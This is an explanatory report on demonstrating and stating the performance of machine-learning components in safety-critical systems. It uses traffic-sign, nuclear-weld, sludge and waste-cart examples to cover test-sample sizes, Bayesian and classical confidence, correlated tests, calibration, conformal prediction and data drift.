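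A second requirement, for robustness, is that the 0.90 must hold across a table of conditions with four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscured signs and three of damaged signs. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data must cover every viable one. The BSI example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Spread evenly, they would give about 30 images per combination, or fewer than one for each type of sign. Some combinations can't occur, but even a large dataset can contain very few images of a particular sign in particular weather.

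The car is for Britain, but the images came from German roads and a different camera. The developers in the example removed signs that British roads don't have, checked that the cameras were comparable and created artificial images because they had too few of heavy rain. These steps are reasonable, and they belong in the statement because a reader who sees only "52,000 road images" would assume the images were real and taken in Britain.

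For verification, people outside the development team assemble a fresh set of images that deliberately over-represents hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. This helps find weaknesses, but the score doesn't estimate how often the model will fail on an ordinary drive. Unless the performance statement describes the mix of cases, readers can't tell whether the score reflects typical or worst conditions. In the BSI example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting in the image-processing software, and somebody has to convert it into metres of visibility before a driver or a road authority can use it. The stated aim was to match a competent human driver in fog, but the haze test measures only the model.

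The developers may have to compress the model to fit it on the car's small computer, and compression can make it less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the final hardware. A performance statement should identify the compressed model as the exact version it describes.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. This shows that the method is usable, but not yet that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues themselves say that how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements is an open question, and the stop-sign example is weakest at this step.

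### Three nuclear applications and their targets

The applications in ONR's April 2026 report are at an earlier stage, and most of their targets are a line or two long. They came from four dutyholders, including Rolls-Royce Submarines and Sellafield, and all use models that do one task and stop learning before they enter service. ONR has not formally assessed any of the applications. Comparing their targets with the contents above is still useful, because a safety case would eventually have to build on those targets.

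A radiographer currently examines X-ray images of welds for pores, lack of fusion and other defects that could let radioactive material leak. In the proposal, one model sorts the images into cleared and defective, and another sorts the defects into acceptable and actionable. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at 95% confidence. This means the 95% lower confidence bound on the detection probability, calculated from the test results, must be at least 90%.

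Unlike most targets, this one includes a bound, but it leaves out false alarms. That omission is serious because the developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the test can't measure how often the system flags a sound weld. A model that flagged every image would pass, yet most radiographs will presumably show sound welds, since defects are scarce in high-quality manufacturing, according to ONR.

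It is also unclear whether the 90% target applies to each model or to the pair. If each model handles 90% of actionable defects correctly, the pair handles 81%. The target doesn't include a defect size either. Adelard would expect better performance on larger defects, so a test made up mostly of large defects could reach 90% even if the model missed most of the small ones.

The human check is limited because the radiographer does not see most of the cleared films. ONR describes the check in two ways. In one, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically looks at cleared ones. In the other, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 films and 20 defects, a model that meets the target exactly would miss two. If the radiographer rereads one cleared film in ten, each missed defect has a one-in-ten chance of being found. Sampling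 over many months is a sound way to measure the miss rate, but it leaves most of the missed defects undetected in the pipes.

**Sludge drops.** A camera films drops of waste sludge. The AI traces how each drop's outline changes, and the software uses this to estimate how runny the sludge is. A qualified operator uses the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary aim is for the AI to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three.

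"Correctly" has no definition yet. The statement would need a margin of error, with separate limits for each direction if overestimating the runniness is more dangerous than underestimating it. It would also need a limit on how often a set may fall short. If the model gets each drop right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, about 90% of sets will have at least two correct. But the model could easily misread all three drops if they come from one batch and are filmed through the same dirty lens. The operator also needs a rule for when the three readings disagree. Taking the middle one would work, since it always lies within the margin if at least two of the readings do. The developers have not built the training dataset yet, and it will probably come from a test rig that drops materials with known properties, so somebody will have to show that real sludge behaves like those materials.

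**Waste sorting.** In the last application, the AI picks out specific items from mixed waste by sight, which operators now do by hand. A separate, non-AI gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of those items. The manual process combines inspection with gamma checks and sends no items to the wrong waste route. The dutyholder wants to work faster while still sending none to the wrong route. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to pick out.

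The 80% detection figure describes present performance, while the target is zero errors. It comes with no item count, bound or false-alarm rate. An assessor would also want to know how many items the manual record of zero errors covers. A larger problem is that the safeguard may not catch items the AI misses. As ONR describes it, the gamma detector verifies the items that the AI has identified, so it would catch an item picked out by mistake. But the AI overlooks about one item in five, and those items would never reach the detector unless the full design also scans what is left behind. The statement "80% detection, backed by an independent gamma check" would therefore be true but could mislead nearly all readers about which errors the check can catch.

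### A poor and a good statement for the welds

A poor statement for the weld application might read as follows:

> The AI system detects weld defects with over 90% accuracy, in line with the industry standard, and a qualified radiographer remains in the loop.

A program that cleared every film could achieve the accuracy, and the radiographer might look at only one film in fifty. The better version below keeps the task and the 90% target from the sandbox. All other details, including the test results, are illustrative.

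> Weld Reader 3.1 combines the detection and classification models, in the compressed form that runs on the inspection workstation. It reads radiographs of stainless-steel pipe welds with walls 10 to 25 mm thick and flags those with an actionable defect. A radiographer reads every flagged film and only a random tenth of the cleared ones. At the threshold in use, the system flagged 285 of 300 films with an actionable defect (95%; at least 92% at 95% confidence, against a target of 90%). It also flagged 160 of 2,000 films without one (8%). An inspection company that took no part in the training chose the films from two earlier projects, and two of its radiographers agreed on the right answer for each. The system did worst on lack of fusion, finding 52 of 60 (87%; at least 77%), and most of the misses were faint lines along the edge of the weld. Until this improves, every cleared weld in a safety-critical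 pipe also gets an ultrasonic test. The figures assume the same X-ray source and scanner settings as in the test, and the workstation rejects films that don't match. Nobody has tested the system on repaired welds, so a radiographer reads all of those.

The second statement makes the system look worse and would take far more work to produce, since someone has to find and label 2,300 films. But it gives the assessor more detail to question. The system meets its 90% target overall but misses it for lack-of-fusion defects. The target doesn't mention defect types, so the dutyholder and the assessor would have to decide whether that is a pass. They could also ask whether an ultrasonic test finds the faint edge defects that the model misses.

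## How much testing does a stated performance figure need?

The illustrative weld system met its target of 90% detection at 95% confidence in a test on 300 defective films. Such films are scarce, but the system could have met the target with as few as 29, provided it found the defect in every one.

### The smallest test that supports a 90% claim

Suppose a system's true detection rate is 90%, and the result on one film has no bearing on the next. The system finds the first defect with probability 0.9, the first two with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the first *n* with probability 0.9 to the power *n*, which is about 0.052 for 28 films and 0.047 for 29. A system with a lower detection rate would be even less likely to find all 29. So if a system finds all 29, either its true rate is at least 90% or it got a lucky result that had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. Engineers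 report this as "at least 90% at 95% confidence".

If the system misses one film, the tester has to add the chance that a 90% system would miss none to the chance that it would miss exactly one. With 46 films, the chance of missing none is 0.008. The chance of missing exactly one is 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 0.040, because the miss could be on any of the 46 films. The total is 0.048, just under 5%, whereas 45 films would give 0.052. If the system misses two, the sum has three terms and first drops below 5% at 61 films.

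In general, for *k* misses in *n* cases and a true detection rate *p*:

P(*k* or fewer misses) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *p*)ʲ *p*ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* cases the system misses. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which the sum equals 5%. This is the Clopper-Pearson method.

| Defects missed | Cases needed to support 90% | Cases needed to support 99% |
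|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than raising the detection rate. Supporting a 90% detection rate takes 29 tests without a miss at 95% confidence and 44 at 99% confidence, while supporting a 99% rate at 95% confidence takes 299. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), a paper from the US standards institute NIST on detectors for hidden contraband, gives the number of tests needed when there are no misses as log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(detection rate), rounded up. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so the weld system would have to pass 299 sound welds without flagging any to support a false-alarm rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

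The smallest test is also the hardest for a good system to pass. A system whose true detection rate is 95% will find all 29 defects only about 23% of the time. The same system would pass a 300-film test against the same 90% target more than nine times in ten. A dutyholder who has only 29 films should expect to fail unless the system is much better than the target.

### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the test procedure, so a system that passes all 29 tests doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough.

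If developers submit 1,000 models, of which 900 detect 89% of defects and 100 detect 99%, about 31 of the weaker models will pass the 29-film test by luck, along with about 75 of the stronger ones. Nearly three in ten of the models that pass are therefore below 90%, even though they all met the target "at 95% confidence". To work out the chance that a particular model is good enough, an assessor also needs to know how common good models were before the test.

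A Bayesian calculation includes that information by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updating it with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that "95% confidence" has radically different meanings in classical and Bayesian calculations, although people base decisions on both. A performance statement should say which kind it uses.

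The same result can also support several claims. For a detector that gets 29 out of 30 right, Gilliam and colleagues calculate that its success rate is above 85% with 95% confidence, above 90% with 81% confidence, and above 95% with 44% confidence. A supplier who chose the success rate and confidence level after seeing the result could advertise whichever pair sounded best, so the dutyholder should fix the confidence level beforehand.

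The stated confidence needs to account for any retests the procedure allows. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes how the aerospace industry qualifies people who inspect metal parts for cracks. An inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 passes. One who misses a single crack may try 17 more and passes by finding them all, for a total of 45 out of 46. Each result by itself supports a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. But an inspector whose true rate is 90% has two ways to pass, with a combined probability of about 7.2%, so the full procedure gives just under 93% confidence.

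### Plotting detection against defect size

The calculation also assumes that every case is equally hard. Inspectors generally find large cracks more easily than small ones, so ASTM requires the 29 cracks to be of the same type and size.

Engineers in non-destructive testing, who inspect parts without damaging them, often plot the probability of detection against defect size. They test the system on defects of many sizes, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit an S-shaped curve. In an invented example, the curve shows the system finding half of weld defects 1 mm long, 90% of those 2 mm long and nearly 99% of those 3 mm long. The engineers then add a 95% lower confidence bound. If that bound reaches 90% only at 2.6 mm, they can claim 90% detection at 95% confidence for defects of 2.6 mm, but not 2 mm.

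NASA accepts either approach for critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) puts the minimum at 40 to 60 defects of varying size for a curve and 29 defects for a single size. The US Air Force prefers the curve because it is more useful, according to guidance from AFGROW, a crack-growth analysis program. A designer can read from the curve the smallest defect that inspectors will reliably find, then check that the part can survive anything smaller.

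But the curve requires a further assumption. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* applies only if defect size predicts detection and can be measured accurately. For an AI component, size may not predict detection. For example, a long faint line at the edge of a weld might be harder to find than a short dark one. The dutyholder would then have to plot contrast as well as length, or fit a separate curve for each defect type.

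Koshti and colleagues also describe a way to use fewer than 29 defects. It uses the strength of the signal from each defect, which carries more information than a record of hits and misses. The method assumes a particular statistical distribution for those signals, and its users have to check that the signal keeps rising with defect size. An AI model's internal score could take the place of the signal only if the developers first showed that it meets both conditions.

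People also apply finished curves to cases they weren't made for. *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes engineers applying a curve for one thickness of metal to a range of others, and curves for pipes to flat plates. Developers short of defects can create artificial ones by editing the recorded signals of real ones, but according to guidance hosted by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the main standards do not cover or endorse this. Developers who count films edited this way towards their 29 should therefore expect an assessor to ask for a justification.

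### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = 3.00 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, the denominator is almost exactly *p*, so the tester needs about 3 ÷ *p* demands without a failure. Equivalently, after *n* demands with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 ÷ *n*.

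To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the dutyholder needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Running 30,000 tests is expensive but possible. If people stepped in front of the waste cart 100 times every working day, the tests would take 300 working days. Someone would have to check each result, and the model would have to stay unchanged throughout.

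Claims about continuous operation give a failure rate per hour instead of per demand. The best-known requirement is that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to support that claim, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take about 342 years.

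### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, examines ways around this problem. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, it would take more than 1.1 million years on average to see one failure when testing a single copy, and about 114,000 years with ten copies.

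Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each fault takes longer to find as failures become rarer, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

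*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. After each repair, only another long run without failures can restore confidence. This problem is presumably worse for a trained model, since its developers can't confine a repair to a few lines of code.

Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same mission target falls to 16 days. They thought this was little help for flight control, where software handles ten or more inputs a second. The calculation is more encouraging for a protective device that acts once in several years, if engineers can test it quickly and judge each result automatically.

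Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failing. The classical answer was three billion, so both methods require testing on the order of a billion hours.

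They don't think the requirement is foolish. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system is one of many on board. But they argue that manufacturers might meet the requirement without being able to know it until the aircraft had flown for a very long time. They also consider good development methods, formal proofs and backup versions, and conclude that these only slightly raise the level of reliability engineers can demonstrate.

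*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. One remedy Littlewood and Strigini discuss is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. For the cart, this means a bumper switch and a low speed limit.

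### When the tests are not independent

Each calculation so far treats every test as an independent trial. Suppose the weld team has 290 images of defects, ten from each of 29 welds, and the system detects the defect in every image. If the team counts these as 290 independent trials, the lower bound on the detection rate is 99%. But the ten images of a weld show the same defect in the same metal, so a system that finds it in one will probably find it in the others.

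Statisticians describe this with a correlation. It is 0 if the result on one image does not help predict the other nine, and 1 if all ten always succeed or fail together. Let *v* be the variance, a measure of random spread, of a single result. For ten independent images, the variance of the total is 10*v*. If the correlation is 0.5, each of the 90 ordered pairs of images adds 0.5*v*, so the variance is 55*v*, which is 5.5 times as large. The 290 images therefore give about as much information as 290 ÷ 5.5, or 53, independent ones. The divisor is called the design effect. Its general formula is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images in each group and *ρ* is the correlation.

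With 53 independent images and no misses, the lower bound falls from 99% to about 94%. This figure is approximate because the formula describes the spread of an average and works less well when failures are very rare. The team also cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no misses. The cautious choice is to count the 29 welds, which brings the bound back to 90%. The reduction could be even larger for the cart. If its 1,000 photographs showed 40 workers, 25 times each, with the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 77 independent photographs.

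Test results can also depend on earlier ones, as when a dirty lens causes failures all afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the model, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. The assessor must then state their confidence that failures cluster, instead of assuming that they don't.

Dependence weakens backup arrangements for the same reason. The sludge application aims for at least two correct drops in every three. If each reading is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two with probability 0.243, so the application meets its target 97.2% of the time. If the lens is dirty 5% of the time and the model then misreads every drop, but the overall rate is still 90%, it meets the target only 94.2% of the time and so fails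 about twice as often. If all three readings always succeed or fail together, it meets the target 90% of the time, the same as a single reading. The worst case is when errors always come in pairs, which lowers the success rate to 85%, below that of a single reading.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Their experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, undermined engineers' hope that such programs would fail independently. With independence, a majority vote among three programs that each fail once in a million runs would fail only about three times in a trillion. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even teams who never communicate can write programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, two weld models trained on different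 films might both miss the same faint line.

Testing may not expose the problem either. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

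### Reused test sets and small subgroups

Developers usually test more than one version of a model. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 29 films, each version has a true detection rate of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Each version has a 4.7% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is about 62%. If the developers submit that version and report its score of 29 out of 29, the safety case's claim of 95% confidence is false, even though its arithmetic looks correct.

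The developers could compensate by making the test stricter for every version. To keep the chance that any of 20 candidates passes by luck below 5%, each would need about 57 detections out of 57. This works only if the developers fix the list of candidates in advance. No simple correction applies if they adjust each version to avoid the last one's misses. The dutyholder should therefore keep a separate set of unseen films for the chosen version, and budget for another set in case that version fails and needs a redesign.

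Subgroups also multiply the number of cases needed. If the statement has to support 90% for each of five defect types in three bands of wall thickness, there are 15 groups, which at 29 films each need 435 films. Even a system that detects 98% of defects in every group would find all 435 only once in about 6,500 attempts, so each group needs enough films to allow for some misses. If the illustrative weld system had found 57 of its 60 lack-of-fusion defects, matching its overall rate of 95%, it would still have fallen short of the target for that group, because a group with three misses needs 76 films.

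A dutyholder with few films can use most of them for the groups where a miss would do the most harm, and report a wide bound for the other groups. Merging groups narrows the bound but assumes that the system performs about equally well in all of them.

### Combining prior belief with failure-free operation

Assessors often know something about a system before testing begins, such as that it has a simple backup that engineers have verified thoroughly. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify so much detail. Zhao and colleagues warn that analysts who choose a convenient mathematical shape for these probabilities add assumptions that nobody has checked. When a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

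In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal." Many priors are consistent with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a choice among them.

One of their examples suits the waste cart because it concerns automated vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural settings. The design goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, and the assessor is 90% sure that the vehicle meets it. The claim to be supported is weaker, at one failure in 1,000 miles. If testing produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, which is the worst failure rate consistent with the assessor's belief. It puts the other 10% at a rate just above one failure in 1,000 miles, where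 the vehicle fails the claim but testing is least likely to reveal it.

The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a failure multiplies them by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The odds reach that level after about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by the rule of three. If the assessor had been only 10% sure at the start, the same formula would require about 5,700 miles, so the method can increase the amount of testing as well as reduce it.

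The saving assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every mile, that the miles are independent, and that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than the design goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about anything better. Most importantly, somebody has to justify the 90%. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects, and the assessor started from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) that the next project will succeed. To reach 90%, the assessor would need eight similar products that had all met the goal. Few developers of AI components have such a record, so the belief will probably have to rest on the conventional safeguards around the model.

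One failure can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Once a failure has occurred, the least favourable prior is one under which a vehicle that meets its goal is almost perfect, so the failure is strong evidence that this vehicle doesn't meet it. In an example with 43 fatal accidents on public roads, the method required about 16 times as many miles as the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues also show that the least favourable prior depends on the quantity the assessor wants to bound. A prior that gives a conservative figure for the confidence in a failure rate may give an optimistic figure for the average failure rate, so an analyst can't reuse one pessimistic prior for every quantity.

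They extend the method to a new version of a system. In their road-vehicle example, the old version has driven just enough miles without a fatal accident to support its claim. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs a little over a quarter as many miles as the old one. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs almost two and a half times as many. An unsupported assurance that an update "should be at least as good" therefore does very little to support the claim for the new version.

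The method also depends on what the dutyholder has recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. In their illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. A log that only counts failures would show four, and the assessor couldn't tell how many were misses. They found that even a deliberately cautious use of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims. The cart's dutyholder should therefore log false stops and missed people separately from the first trip, and keep the pictures so that somebody can check each entry.

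## What remains uncertain after testing, and how can it be stated and tracked?

The illustrative weld system flagged 285 of 300 defective films, and the lower bound of 92% on its detection rate allows for sampling error. The bound holds only if the test films resemble those the system will read in service and the radiographers labelled them correctly. Testing ten times as many films of the same kind would bring the bound closer to the observed rate, but would not make either assumption more certain.

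In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) look for doubts in three parts of a safety argument: the context (the description of the task and its setting), the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. They grade each doubt on a scale devised by the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level covers doubt from random variation and limited data, which statisticians can express as a variance or a confidence interval. A higher level covers doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for which an expert might offer a subjective probability. The top level covers doubt about whether anybody understands the situation well enough to know which evidence would be relevant. People can describe that doubt or rank it against others, but they can't measure it reliably.

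### Doubts that a test score does not cover

The mix of defects in the test films may differ from the mix where the system will be used. Lack of fusion accounted for 60 of the 300 test defects, and the system found 87% of those and 97% of the rest. If half the defects in a new plant were lack of fusion, the system would find about 92% overall, and if the share rose above roughly two-thirds, the detection rate would fall below the 90% target. Engineers can estimate the effect of a different mix when they know which feature matters and have tested each kind, but not when nobody recorded the feature, such as the welder's technique.

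Wrong labels can also distort the score. Two radiographers agreed on the answer for each film, but both could have overlooked the same faint defect. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 films they labelled sound showed a defect, and the system flagged two of those. The true result would be 287 out of 310, or 93%, and the test would have counted two correct flags as false alarms. The dutyholder can estimate the labelling error by cutting open a random sample of welds. It could also use artificial images with known defects, but Burton and Herd warn that these may not match real conditions well enough.

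Testing can't show how many requirements nobody thought of. The dutyholder can only describe this uncertainty or change the design so that it matters less. Burton and Herd offer remedies for a pedestrian detector whose engineers can't fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One is to require the vehicle to detect all obstacles, human or not. The waste cart could likewise stop for anything in its path, so nobody would have to decide whether a leg behind a drum counts as a person, though the cart would then also stop for litter.

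An out-of-distribution input, such as a worker in a silver heat suit, is unlike the data that developers used to train and test the model. Developers often add a second piece of software to flag such inputs. According to Burton and Herd, engineers must define a normal input before they can define an unusual one, and unusual inputs are so rare that there is little evidence on how well the software catches them. It is also hard to tell how many of the model's failures they cause. A test with staged unusual inputs would measure the share that the software catches, but only for the kinds that testers thought to include. A design limit works better when the condition is physical. For example, the workstation refuses films with the wrong scanner settings.

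The score may also have little to do with harm. The cart's detection rate is calculated per picture, but an injury depends on whether the cart stops. The dutyholder can test whether the two are connected by sending the cart towards a moving dummy several hundred times with different versions of the detector. If the cart doesn't stop more reliably with the higher-scoring versions, the score is the wrong measure. The trial results are numerical, but somebody still has to judge whether the dummy moves enough like a person.

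Finally, the inputs, the equipment or the model may change over time, which engineers call drift. Nobody can say in advance how large the change will be, but the dutyholder can limit how long it goes unnoticed by retesting on a schedule and watching for signs of change.

### Confidence values and calibration

Many models attach a confidence value to each answer. If those values were trustworthy, the system could use them to decide how to handle each case, for example by sending uncertain films to a radiographer. Adelard has doubts about these values, so developers have to check whether they are trustworthy.

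A model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. To check this, testers group answers with similar confidence values and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. The direction of the gap also matters, because an overconfident model lets wrong answers through, while an underconfident one mostly wastes the radiographer's time. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) therefore scores overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

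Calibration alone doesn't make the values useful. A model that gets 5% of films wrong could report a 5% chance of error on every film. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the radiographer couldn't tell which films to reread. A model with the same error rate that correctly reported a 1% chance of error on nine films in ten and 41% on the rest would help much more. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the reported chance of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The uninformative model scores 0.048 and the informative one 0.033.

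Developers can often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that classify satellite images. The researchers chose the number using clean images, then tested the models on images with heavy cloud added. For one model, the calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it, so the reported confidence was off by about 40 percentage points either way. Averaging several models helped somewhat but left large errors.

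### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a list of plausible ones, and guarantees how often the list contains the right answer. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) applies it to photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 0 (no diabetic eye disease) to 4 (the most advanced form).

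The method starts with 366 set-aside images whose grades are known. In its simplest version, each image gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct grade, so a high score means the model did badly. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 331st lowest of the 366 scores. For a new image, the software calculates the score each of the five grades would get if it were correct, and lists every grade whose score is at or below the threshold. The output might be "moderate or severe".

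The guarantee is:

P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

Here *α*, the error rate the developers will accept, is 0.1. The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 367 places in the ranking of all the scores, and 331 ÷ 367 is just over 90%. It works for any model, but a poor one produces longer lists.

The condition is that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is plausible if all the images come from one clinic in one period. A new camera can break the condition. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that a change in the mix of diagnoses can also break it.

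Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose the lists contain the right answer 95% of the time for the easy eight-ninths of cases, but only 50% of the time for the rest. The overall figure would still be 90%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports this pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. The forecasts for high-risk patients were not cautious enough, but the average hid this because those for the easily predicted majority were too cautious.

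Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases. For a 95% target, a group with fewer than 19 calibration cases gets no usable threshold, so the method has to list every possible answer. The Alzheimer's researchers combined separate calibration with pooling of data across groups. This restored the target coverage for every high-risk group except the rarest (fewer than 20 calibration patients) and some overlaps between rare groups.

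### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a model and estimates its chance of error from measurable conditions, such as light or steam, rather than from the model's own confidence. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls such an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound on the chance of error at a stated confidence level.

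For the cart, a decision tree might sort the test results into clear air and steam. If the detector found the person in all 299 independent tests in clear air and all 29 in steam, the wrapper would report a chance of error of at most 1% in clear air and at most 10% in steam, both at 95% confidence. However, a tiny increase in measured steam can move a picture across the dividing line and raise the reported bound from 1% to 10%. The bounds depend on each group of tests being similar to the conditions it represents in service.

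The system then has to use the estimate. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes designs for this and treats ordinary error handling as the special case in which uncertainty is either 0 or 1. With values in between, the cart could drive normally at 1% uncertainty and creep forward at 10%. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues applied a wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory method for analysing cells, so that users rather than the system could decide whether to rely on each result.

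### How these methods hold up when the data shift

Hasan and colleagues met their 90% coverage target on images from the original collection. On images from another Indian clinic, coverage fell to between 66% and 86%, depending on the model and the version of the method, and for severe disease it was as low as 30%. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of the clinic's. When the researchers restricted the lists to neighbouring grades, one model's coverage of severe disease rose from 75% to 94.5%, against a target of 95%. But its lists averaged three of the five grades, which leaves much of the diagnosis to the doctor.

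Engineering data show a similar decline. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. On test cases similar to the training data, the four conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. On harder cases, including concrete older than any in the training data and an engine fault the models had never seen, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an answer. These shifts were deliberately severe, so the figures warn that coverage can fall sharply but don't predict how far it would fall in a typical installation.

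The methods failed in different ways. In one test, models trained on building designs with glazing levels of up to 25% had to predict heating load at 40%. Models built from decision trees predicted the same load as at 25%, and their ranges did not shift either, so the ranges covered only 2% to 4% of cases. Another method widens its ranges for inputs further from the training data. With one setting, its ranges covered every case in a naval dataset, but they were twice as wide as the whole spread of real values.

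The twelfth method can refuse to answer, and did so on 85% of the hard cases on average. Refusal is often the safest response, but a plant whose weld system refused 85% of films would need radiographers to read them. Refusal isn't a complete safeguard either, because the method was right on only 67% of the few concrete samples it did answer.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a steeper fall for models that detect kidney disease, to between 21% and 25% against a target of 90%. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use because the test covered only 97 patients, and their records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the training data.

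A method can still be useful when new data don't meet the conditions for its guarantee. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports a test on 789 lymphoma samples that differed measurably from the original data. The model alone misclassified 129 of them, and conformal prediction flagged 112 of those errors as uncertain. How much work this saves depends on how many correct classifications it also flags.

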